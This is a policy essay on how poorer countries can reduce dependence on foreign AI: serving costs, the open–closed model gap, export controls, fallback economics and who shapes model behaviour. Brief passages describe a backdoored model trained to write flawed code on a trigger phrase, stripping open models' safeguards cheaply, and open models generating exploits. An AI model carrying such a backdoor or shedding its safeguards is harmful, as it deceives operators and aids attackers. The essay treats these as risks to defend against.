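The cost per million tokens is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the millions of tokens they serve in an hour. Indian companies bid about $1.50 an hour for an H100. A helpline the size of PROMPTS, with 12,000 questions a day and 1,300 tokens for each question and answer, handles 15.6 million tokens a day, or 0.65 million an hour. Running V4 Pro on 16 H100s for that helpline alone would cost $24 an hour, or about $37 per million tokens. The table compares this with Qwen, with DeepSeek's mid-sized V4 Flash, and with buying V4 Pro from DeepSeek at the prices ApX lists, $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per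 million output tokens.

| Model | Size of weights | H100 chips | Cost per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, own chips | 27 GB | 1 | $36 | $2.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, own chips | 160 GB | 4 | $144 | $9.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, own chips | 865 GB | 16 | $576 | $36.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, bought from DeepSeek | – | – | $8 | $0.53 |

The same model would cost 70 times as much if the helpline ran it alone, because the chips would be nearly idle. V4 Pro's design makes this worse. It uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights to produce each token, so each token takes little computing, but all the weights have to stay in memory. That suits a company with millions of users better than a small one. The 16 chips would match DeepSeek's price only if they served 45 million tokens an hour, the load of about 70 such helplines.

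A busy cluster may well be able to do that. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of up to 90% on tokens because its serving software is so efficient. DeepSeek published that software in October, so other operators can now use it. This strengthens the case for neighbouring countries to share chips. Cassava had 248 servers running in Cape Town in June, each with enough memory for a full copy of V4 Pro.

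A single helpline would do better with the small model. It costs $36 a day, which is more than DeepSeek's service but 15% of what Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 would cost for the same questions, and nobody abroad could close the account. A second chip for breakdowns would double the bill to about $26,000 a year, and the engineers who look after the system would probably cost more than that.

### How far open models trail closed ones

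Estimates of the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones range from about three to ten months. They differ mostly because researchers tested different things and counted in different ways.

In Epoch AI's own measurements, collected in *Open-weight models*, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on a general index that combines many tests. An October 2025 estimate of the gap was about three months. The gap is six to seven months on hacking tasks and about seven on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

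Another way to measure the gap is to find how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June, Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, so the 3.4 months is a better measure of how old GLM-5.2's abilities were than of how long an open model would take to match Fable 5.

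*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8–10 months behind on tests with private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them, so the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. The post measures each gap from when a closed model passed a score to when an open model first did, so a gap can be ten months even if the open model was catching up fast.

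The US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank.

| Method | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index at a fixed score | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
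| Epoch AI, furniture photographs | September 2026 | about 7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | spring 2026 | about 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |

An eight-month gap hardly matters for much of what poorer countries' governments want from AI. PROMPTS answers questions about diet with a version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and nearly any open model from this year would be far more capable. ORF Middle East argues that open models only need to be good enough for most office work, that Chinese ones already are, and that buyers then choose on price. Use in the United States supports this argument. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help the rental company Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, nearly seven times the volume of PROMPTS.

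Open-weight models are becoming more useful for programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did paid work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Open models also outperform some closed ones. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 in September on a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 at 44 and Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash at 41.

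The gap matters most in cybersecurity, where it helps decide whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first. Even there, it has narrowed faster than Anthropic expected in June, when the company estimated that other developers would need 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits at a comparable level, according to a November report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees add that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

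A Ghanaian bank that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing can therefore download a model similar to the one Glasswing's members received in April, but so can criminals who want to rob the bank. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. Banks that install updates late are especially vulnerable to this technique.

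### Who uses them in Africa, Asia and Latin America

The adapted models already described in Africa and Latin America all started from American weights, either Meta's Llama or, in South Africa, Google's Gemma.

The clearest case of a switch is in Southeast Asia, where AI Singapore, which develops the regional SEA-LION models, released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, built on Alibaba's open Qwen, in late 2025. People's Daily reports in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that Qwen supports 119 languages and that Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. No Southeast Asian institution could have paid for that training. Latam-GPT's engineers, by comparison, worked with 0.3 trillion tokens. In India, Sarvam rents out Chinese models alongside its own through its Token Factory.

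Worldwide figures suggest that Chinese models now lead among open ones. They made up 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the site where most developers get open models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). People's Daily reports that they have ranked first for 29 straight weeks on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Both outlets are Chinese state media, but ORF Middle East also found that the Chinese share on OpenRouter was above 45% in April, up from under 2% in October 2024.

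None of this measures how much Kenyans or Peruvians use these models. Download counts include automated repeats, and the OpenRouter figures cover only developers who use that service. Payments are a poor measure too. Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash told the congressional committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, yet DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Congress needed document requests to learn this about two large American companies, so a Kenyan regulator is unlikely to know which models companies in Nairobi are running.

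Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks the case for open weights in poorer countries is stronger than current use suggests. He argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that countries without training chips can still download small models and adapt them on ordinary servers, so limits on open weights would push them back towards foreign clouds or unsupervised use. He concedes that this does not enable them to train their own models.

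### The charge that Chinese models copy American ones

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Officials had made a similar charge against Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July. The congressional committees went further in November, saying that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken this way.

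China denies that its firms distilled American models. In July the Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* said that some Chinese models came out very soon after their American rivals and lead in certain abilities. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, accused the US of protecting a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* observes that the ministry denies the allegation while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

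The ministry is right that American firms learn from Chinese models too. Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron series. But DeepSeek's licence permits that, whereas OpenAI blocks access from China. The claim that everyone distils doesn't answer a charge about fake accounts. Copying also can't explain V4 Pro's efficiency. With very long inputs, it needs only 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and nobody can learn a design like that by reading another model's answers.

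The dispute matters to poorer countries because it could affect the supply of open models. If Chinese developers do depend on the outputs of American models, better American defences against copying would slow them down, and the free models available in Nairobi and Lima would improve more slowly. The lag of four to eight months doesn't settle the dispute, since a company would lag whether it copied American models or followed them without copying.

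American policy could also reach foreign users through American companies. The committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring companies to list the AI components in their products, and funding American open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The proposals come from two Republican chairmen who want an American alternative, and none would forbid a Kenyan ministry from using Qwen. An October order from the Department of Homeland Security already keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert find it unclear whether the order covers models that others have adapted from DeepSeek's.

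An Indian software firm with American government clients might have to prove that its product contains nothing derived from a Chinese model, which is difficult because a model's origin is hard to trace once someone has retrained and renamed it. Sanctions on a Chinese developer would have a wider effect, because Hugging Face and Amazon are American and might have to remove its models. A ministry that relies on a model should keep its own copy of the files, which for V4 Pro fit on a single hard drive.

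### Will new versions keep coming?

A downloaded model does not get worse, but the alternatives improve, so users still depend on developers to publish new weights. Beijing has begun to regulate such releases. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October.

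Beijing's draft rules cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. They exempt foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, which is the reverse of Lutnick's June letter. The rules could therefore create new obstacles for a company waiting for the next set of weights, but not for a user of DeepSeek's website.

China's draft export controls look like a small obstacle to open-weight models for now. They exclude technology already made public through an open release, and new open releases would get simplified licences. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists outright bans that include the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents for defence and government, which no one expected to be able to download. *China won't stop its AI from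 going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Brand and Lambert call the alarm overblown, though they note that the draft creates a framework Beijing could tighten later.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft came out. People's Daily celebrated it as the largest open model in the world, which state media would hardly have done if the government wanted such releases to stop.

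Beijing has its own reasons to want open-weight releases to continue. The congressional committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. They also cite researchers at a state academy who hoped cheap exports would create lasting reliance on Chinese technology. The committees say that state investment and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even when Beijing takes no action.

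That leverage is weaker than a hosting company's, but it could grow if a government built all its services around one family of models. Subsidised releases could also end for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta, whose Llama models are the basis of many projects in poorer countries, kept its newer Muse Spark closed and promised to open it, but had not done so by early September, according to RedMonk.

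If Chinese firms stopped releasing open weights, other sources would remain. In October the American company Reflection released Beam 1.0, which has 501 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 license. Brand and Lambert rate it the strongest permissively licensed American open model, though not the best open model overall. Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma are also available. A ministry that had to switch to one of these could keep its service running, but with a less capable model, perhaps several months behind.

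It would also have to repeat its own training. Latam-GPT's training was estimated to cost $360,000, so scaling down by model size, the same training on a 27-billion-weight model should cost around $140,000. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

### The same model on three different machines

Whether V4 reduces a ministry's dependence depends on where the ministry runs it. DeepSeek releases the weights under the MIT licence, but its hosted service has a separate platform agreement. Someone who types questions into DeepSeek's website is using an open-weight model, but they depend on DeepSeek in the same way a Claude user depends on Anthropic, and their questions go to a Chinese company. The congressional committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to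 China, and the same would hold for servers in Kenya.

| | Weights on the ministry's own machines | Weights on a rented foreign cloud | DeepSeek's hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the foreign link fails | Keeps running | Stops, unless the cloud has a local site | Stops |
| Who can change or withdraw it | The ministry | The ministry can change it, and the cloud company can close the account | DeepSeek, and the Chinese government through it |
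| What is still foreign | Chips, the training of the original model, later versions | The same, plus the cloud | Everything except the ministry's own application |

Renting a cloud machine is better than the table suggests, because a ministry that holds the weights can move them to another host. Open weights also give buyers who don't want to own or rent machines a choice of sellers. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers selling it through OpenRouter, whereas users of Fable 5 had no one else to buy it from in June. If one provider closed a ministry's account, the ministry could use the same model through another with little change to its software. Strict licences weaken this protection. Most of those providers would need an agreement with Moonshot, and most charged the same price.

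Having several providers to choose from gives less protection against a government, since one order could cover all the American sellers. A health ministry might sensibly buy access to a strong open model from the cheapest host and keep a small one on a local chip, at $36 a day, in case the host becomes unavailable. The local model would at least have to recognise urgent messages.

Chatham House judges foreign open models significantly better than foreign closed ones for countries other than the US and China, but notes that they still create dependence. ORF Middle East describes the choice as one between two kinds of dependency, because an open licence does not reveal how the developer trained the model. This fairly describes the third test, but it makes the two dependencies sound more equal than they are. A ministry can test a fixed copy of V4 for as long as it likes, knowing it won't change,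 which a hosted service can't guarantee.

Testing has limits, though. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose makers also release the code and training data, from open-weight ones. Anyone can download V4's weights, but nobody can tell what the model will do by reading its 1.6 trillion numbers. A developer could train a model to write flawed code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase. The congressional committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The same is true of American models.

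Running a model locally limits what a hidden flaw could do. Jacaranda's model only has to read a message and write a reply, so an engineer can block it from opening outside connections, running programs or seeing other patients' records, whichever country the weights came from. A coding agent is harder to confine because it has to run programs to be useful, so the country that trained it matters more.

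## Which dependence is worth paying to reduce?

Poorer countries have good reason to pay for a fallback in a few uses of AI, such as defence and some hospital care, but little reason to pay for one everywhere. People disagree about how exposed that would leave them. Some economists think indebted governments should spend on using AI rather than owning it. Some analysts of the AI race reply that suppliers will ration the best models and that cheaper ones won't be good enough.

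### Using AI or owning it

Grigorian (2026), writing for the Center for Global Development in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that many governments are already deep in debt and often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy badly. Wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies, Sirimanne and Tesfachew report in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*. Grigorian sees a cheaper opportunity in governing better and helping businesses use existing AI.

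The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds that countries often pay for ownership without getting it. When each country builds its own system, they lose economies of scale, so every system costs more, and they all still buy parts from American and Chinese companies. The bank calls this a "fragmentation doom loop". Public projects also attract corruption. In Indonesia, officials rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in return for kickbacks, and the state lost about 141 billion rupiah (some $8 million). Investigators caught them, but might not have in a country with weaker checks.

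Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, make a similar case for "middle powers", countries with capable institutions and industry but no frontier developer. They argue that these countries can't win the race to build frontier AI but could lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. They contrast middle powers with the least developed nations, which lack the working bureaucracies that AI could transform, so their advice fits India or Brazil much better than Malawi. Using AI also requires skills, connectivity and data, which governments in poorer countries told the World Bank were their main obstacles.

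The strongest challenge to relying on imports comes from Anton Leicht himself, who still favours importing but no longer expects it to be easy. His May 2026 essay *Cut Off* gives three reasons why developers will ration their best models. First, they fear that criminals will misuse the models and that rivals will train on the models' answers. Second, they are short of chips. Third, once the US government has a say in releases, it will use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as those over trade.

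Because chips are scarce, a company that serves its frontier model to a new country has less computing left for other customers, so a buyer can't count on the size of its market to secure access. Microsoft, by contrast, can sell one more copy of an office program at almost no cost, so it wants every market it can get. Leicht made this argument a month before the June order.

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, explains why a model some months behind the best might not be good enough. In hacking, financial trading and the sale of services at scale, AI systems compete directly, so how good a model a buyer needs depends on what its rivals have. Leicht also expects the companies just behind the frontier to fall further behind as computing gets more expensive, and Chinese developers to publish fewer of their models.

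The evidence on that last prediction is mixed. Moonshot published a very large model as recently as November, and the best open-weight models are still only months behind. But the World Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020.

For most public services, the gap matters less than Leicht's argument suggests, because countries don't compete to provide them. A farmer in Malawi who gets better planting advice still benefits from it when a farmer in Iowa gets even better advice. The delay may also be short, since Leicht accepts that abilities like those of Mythos might be very cheap within a year. His argument is strongest for exporters. An Indian software firm can lose a contract to an American firm with newer models, even if its own AI is as capable as before. Leicht is mainly worried about middle powers, and says that poorer countries usually have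 fewer strategic assets to waste on the wrong policy.

Another objection to using AI without owning it concerns robots rather than models. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) assumes that AI-driven robots will eventually do much of the world's work. Proenca argues that governments should help local firms acquire these robots, because their owners would get rich. If that is right, a Kenyan factory could own its robots and rent the model that runs them. But if the provider cut off access to the model, the robots would stop working as well as the factory's chatbots.

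### Four futures

How much weight to give each side depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones.

Fast progress and a large gap lead to "Chokepoint World". A few companies have models that nobody can easily copy, developers have learned to prevent distillation, and the United States still leads in chips. Washington then has both the motive and the means to restrict access. The other three futures are "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small gap), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small gap) and "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large gap). Judging by the names, simple adoption works best in the first, countries that adopt slowly suffer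 in the second, and different customers get different levels of access in the third. The speed of progress and the size of the gap can move together, and the world can shift from one future to another.

The Carnegie researchers recommend policies that work in several of these futures. Above all, they want countries to hold a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Holding one would help in almost any future, and most of all in Chokepoint World, where the United States would hesitate to cut off a country whose parts it needed. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and hedge against the worst outcomes.

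Progress is fast at the moment, but the size of the gap depends on the use. For PROMPTS, the gap is too small to notice. For a Ghanaian bank facing hackers, a few months could be a long time. A country can therefore be in two of Carnegie's futures at once and choose a different policy for each use.

Few poorer countries could follow the advice on chokepoints. The established chokepoints are chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chip factories, all in rich economies. Taiwan's position goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Chatham House also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, but its advice is for countries that already have industrial strengths. India could hold a position further downstream, for example in biotech production, which Leicht suggests because a drug designed by AI still has to be manufactured.

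### What poorer countries could bargain with

Several raw materials for chips come mainly from poorer countries, but *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's report, finds that mining alone rarely gives a country bargaining power, since most mining countries can't process what they dig up. China can, and it has restricted exports of rare earths and of the technology for processing them. Mining can also do harm at home. Deforestation around mines for critical minerals is three times as fast as around other mines, and Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* warns that rising demand could bring "resource curses" to fragile states.

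Electricity is more promising. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled what makes a country financially attractive for data centres and found that the time it takes to get power matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax breaks, which governments talk about more. India has nevertheless offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers discounted electricity. A government with little money might do better to prepare grid connections early. Brazil and Malaysia already attract the largest cloud companies, according to the World Bank, while South Africa's power cuts put investors off.

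Leicht proposes that countries host American companies' data centres and supply them with electricity, perhaps at a subsidised price, in exchange for a contractual guarantee of continued access to frontier models. If a company broke the contract, the host could cut off the electricity, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run.

The economist Raymond Vernon called this sort of shift in power the "obsolescing bargain". A company can choose any country before it builds, but once it has built it can't easily leave, and the government can then raise taxes or rewrite the deal. Companies know this in advance, and the World Bank notes that they respond by making shorter commitments and transferring fewer skills. A host might therefore get better terms by credibly promising not to abuse its power than by threatening to use it.

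Poorer countries produce plenty of data, but it is harder to sell because it is scattered across agencies, informal systems and language communities, and those communities are often too small to justify a specialised model. Jacaranda's million health questions are unusual because one organisation collected them for one purpose.

The largest sum is in public spending. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Ohlenburg and Chia, 2026) puts public procurement in poorer countries at an average of 13% of GDP, or $5.4 trillion a year. That total implies combined economies of over $41 trillion, so it must include China, which accounts for nearly half. AI is also a small share of what these governments buy. India probably has some influence over its suppliers because it is Anthropic's second-largest market, but Ghana has very little.

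A country can also threaten to switch to a rival power's AI. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that US allies should be willing to turn to China if Washington doesn't give them enough access. The main threat it proposes, to stop sending AI chips to the United States, is useless to a country that makes none. Poorer countries could still buy Chinese AI, and many do, but a threat to switch is more believable from some than from others. The World Bank reports that developing countries in Latin America sell far more to the United States than to any other major power, whereas those in East Asia sell about equally to both. Mexico would therefore risk more than Vietnam by openly choosing a Chinese supplier.

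### Insurance at a price

A government with little leverage can still limit the damage from a cut-off. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, treats sovereignty as a kind of insurance. The economist asks in which parts of AI, and for which uses, control is worth its price, given that a buyer usually has some alternative:

- a similar product, such as synthetic vanilla if Madagascar stopped exporting the natural kind
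- another way of making the same thing
- older technology, such as a paper map
- rebuilding from scratch, which is possible but slow and very expensive

Allas gives Britain's F-35 fighter jets as an example from defence. The jets have no off switch, but the United States could slowly make the fleet less capable by withholding software updates and spare parts. Britain saves the cost of developing its own aircraft and accepts this risk, partly because the United States is a close ally.

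The reasoning fits in one line. Let $p$ be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, $L_0$ the loss without a fallback, $L_1$ the loss with one, $C$ the yearly cost of the fallback and $B$ whatever it earns in an ordinary year. The fallback is worth buying if

$$p\,(L_0 - L_1) > C - B.$$

Dividing both sides by $L_0 - L_1$ gives the break-even chance, the annual risk above which the fallback pays for itself. The table shows this chance for a month-long cut-off, using invented round numbers for the losses to illustrate the method. The calculation assumes that the fallback replaces the service completely and earns nothing in ordinary years.

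| Use of AI | Loss in a month without it | Yearly cost of fallback | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax office chooses which returns to audit | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| A hospital group reads 1,000 X-rays a day | $300,000 | $50,000 | 17% |
| An army spots threats in drone and satellite images | $100 million, in wartime | $400,000 | 0.4% |

For the tax office and the hospitals, the fallback is a small open model on two local chips. At the prices Indian companies bid, the chips cost about $26,000 a year, and the rest of the budget pays for part of an engineer's time. The army gets 16 chips, enough to run DeepSeek's largest model, which cost about $210,000 a year, plus staff.

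The tax office would lose little in a cut-off because most of the money would still come in later. If AI-chosen audits bring in $50 million a year, a month's interruption delays about $4 million. Collecting that three months late, at 10% interest, costs around $100,000. The office would need to expect a cut-off every second year to justify paying for its own model. It could instead keep last year's rules for choosing audits, at almost no cost, and go back to them during a cut-off.

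The hospital figure assumes that doctors elsewhere can read the X-rays for $10 each. A 17% annual chance of a month-long cut-off looks too high so far, since the June order lasted 19 days and affected only the newest models. But the same fallback also covers broken cables, and repairs to the West African ones in 2024 took almost two months. The hospitals' loss could also be much larger than the table shows. Low-income countries have the worst shortage of radiologists, and a cut-off would affect every hospital using the model on the same day. If nobody were free to read the X-rays, cases of tuberculosis would be missed.

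The hospitals could avoid most of the extra cost by using their own model every day, as Jacaranda does. The fallback would then be useful in ordinary years too, which makes $C - B$ small.

For the army, a one-in-250 chance of being cut off during a war would be enough to justify paying to reduce its dependence, and a supplier's government might cut it off precisely because that government objected to the war. The F-35 example also applies to countries that import their weapons. An army's own image-recognition model won't help if its drones can't fly without the same supplier's parts, so the army should check its supply of parts first. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* similarly recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses where control matters more than cost.

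Nobody knows the true chance of a cut-off, which is the main weakness of this method. Writing down the break-even figure still helps a ministry, because an official can usually judge whether 17% is too high without knowing the exact risk.

### The environmental bill

A fallback also uses power and water, and the amounts grow quickly with its size. Syed and colleagues estimated both for a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in several countries. They used national averages for climate and electricity, so their results are rough comparisons.

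| Location of the cluster | Cooling water per year (million litres) | Carbon dioxide per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |
| Sweden | not estimated | 412 |

Bangladesh would emit 35 times as much carbon dioxide as Sweden for the same computing. At $100 a tonne, the extra emissions would cost about $1.4 million a year, adding some 14% to the yearly cost of chips bought for $40,000 each and used for four years. In Kenya, the increase would be less than 2%. The choice to build at home would therefore rarely depend on carbon alone. Backup diesel generators would raise emissions further, because they can emit two to three times as much per unit of electricity as even the dirtiest national grids.

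Water is a more local problem. Bangladesh's 32 million litres would supply nearly 900 people with 100 litres a day for a year. That figure covers only cooling, which accounts for about a quarter of data centres' water use worldwide, according to the World Bank. Most of the rest goes into producing their energy. Syed and colleagues estimate that immersion cooling, which submerges the chips in a liquid, would cut cooling water use by 98% in the United Arab Emirates.

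Some of the larger water figures deserve caution. Syed and colleagues report that India's data centres consumed 150 billion litres in 2024, but the World Bank puts the total for data centres worldwide at about 560 billion a year. It is hard to believe that India, with only a small share of the world's data centres, accounts for more than a quarter of that total.

Bangladesh's draft AI policy calls for central purchasing of chips but doesn't consider where to put them, though more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year. Location can also cause political trouble. In the Malaysian state of Johor, residents are protesting against the rapid spread of data centres. Unlike a private developer, a government that has called its data centre a matter of sovereignty can't move it to another country if residents object.

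Small systems avoid most of this. Adapting an existing model on eight chips for a week emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 4,500 tonnes for training a national model on 4,096 chips. Running the hospitals' two chips constantly in Bangladesh would emit about 28 tonnes a year.

### Stockpiles, second suppliers, contracts and coalitions

Storing an open-weight model is the cheapest protection. A ministry with its own copy of the weights can write down how to start the model on rented chips and practise once or twice a year. Suppose this costs the hospitals $10,000 a year and gets them running again in two days. The break-even chance then falls from 17% to under 4%. Renting chips abroad won't help when the cables are down, but many services could accept that risk. A stored model does little for uses that need the newest one, such as cyber defence.

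A second supplier costs more, because staff must keep the software working with both. The World Bank recommends diversifying within each layer, for example by using two clouds or two models that can replace each other. Choosing each layer from a different country can make things worse, since the parts may not fit together and each may bring its own government's rules. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes combining several import deals for the best models with some domestic capacity below the frontier. A poorer country would come close to this at a modest price by using an American model for everyday work and keeping a tested Chinese open model in reserve.

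Contracts work best for countries with something to trade. In the podcast interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), recorded a week after the June order, Leicht advises governments to sign with companies rather than with the US government, because an unrelated dispute could end a deal with Washington. Each host country would ask for parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. If the US government later blocked access, the companies would lobby to protect their investments.

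No contract could have overridden the June order. Parity with American customers would have helped only once American institutions began to regain access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones, and even then only through lobbying. Smaller customers could ask for terms that are easier to deliver, such as the return of their data and several weeks' notice before a company withdraws a model for its own reasons. Adobe gave its Venezuelan customers three weeks, which is much longer than it takes to start a stored model.

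Countries that negotiate together could ask for more, as Richard Bell hoped African internet providers would by pooling their traffic. Health ministries that buy similar services could negotiate one contract with terms on price, notice and data. They would have to agree on what they want and trust one buyer to act for them, and the Africa AI Council's missed deadlines suggest this would be slow.

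Leicht's most ambitious proposal is for allied countries to build their own frontier model, at an estimated cost of $500 billion over four years. The coalition would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, but no poorer country outside the EU. Africa could not realistically fund such a project itself, since $125 billion a year is roughly 4% of the continent's GDP. Leicht doubts that even rich countries will do it. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, warns that such an all-or-nothing price could become an excuse for doing nothing.

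Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* suggests a cheaper project, in which middle powers pool money and talent to build an open model one or two steps behind the frontier and so keep the market competitive. Poorer countries could benefit without helping to fund the model, because a Kenyan hospital could download it as easily as a Canadian one.

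## Who decides how the AI used in poorer countries behaves?

The company that trains a model decides most of how it behaves, and for poorer countries that company is usually American or Chinese. A local organisation can change some of that behaviour, and far more if it has the model's weights. Suppose a pregnant woman asks an AI helpline whether she can legally end her pregnancy. Her country's law determines the correct answer, but whether she gets it depends partly on how a company in California or Hangzhou trained the model to talk about abortion.

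### Five places where someone sets the behaviour

A model first picks up facts, phrases and opinions from the text its developer trains it on. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the English share of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3 at about 92–95%. Developers also remove text on purpose. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), DeepSeek filtered out data that reflected specifically American views when it built V2, and the model then did worse on tests of alignment with those views. Other influences get in without anyone choosing them. In a *Nature* study described by Fortune (2026), researchers got several Claude and GPT models to reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

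The developer then writes rules for what the model should refuse and how it should answer, and trains the model to follow them in post-training. American companies mostly write these rules themselves, while Chinese companies must also satisfy the state. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes China's approval process for public AI services. A provider submits 2,000 test questions covering risks that include violations of "core socialist values". Its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably and refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

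The operator, such as a health ministry, can add instructions that the model reads before each conversation. It might tell the model to answer in Swahili and follow the ministry's guidelines on abortion. These instructions are the easiest thing to change, but a model may ignore them where they conflict with its post-training.

Filters outside the model can block a request or send it elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed some high-risk conversations to a less capable model, according to Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026).

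Later updates can change how a model behaves. Singh and Sengupta warn that even a national model can drift from its original purpose as its makers retrain it on users' feedback and connect it to outside services. They find that India has no coordinated way of managing this drift.

The table shows who holds each control. It assumes that the foreign firm's local region runs the firm's own model.

| What shapes the behaviour | Hosted access | Foreign firm's local region | Open-weight model run by a ministry | Nationally trained model |
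|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Foreign developer | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, though local engineers can add text | National developer |
| Written rules and post-training | Foreign developer | Foreign developer | Foreign developer first, then local engineers | National developer |
| Operator's instructions | Ministry, within the developer's rules | Ministry, within the developer's rules | Ministry | Ministry |
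| Filters | Foreign developer, though the ministry can add its own | Foreign firm, though the ministry can add its own | Ministry | Ministry or national developer |
| Later updates | Foreign developer | Foreign firm | Ministry chooses whether to install them, and the developer whether to publish them | National developer |

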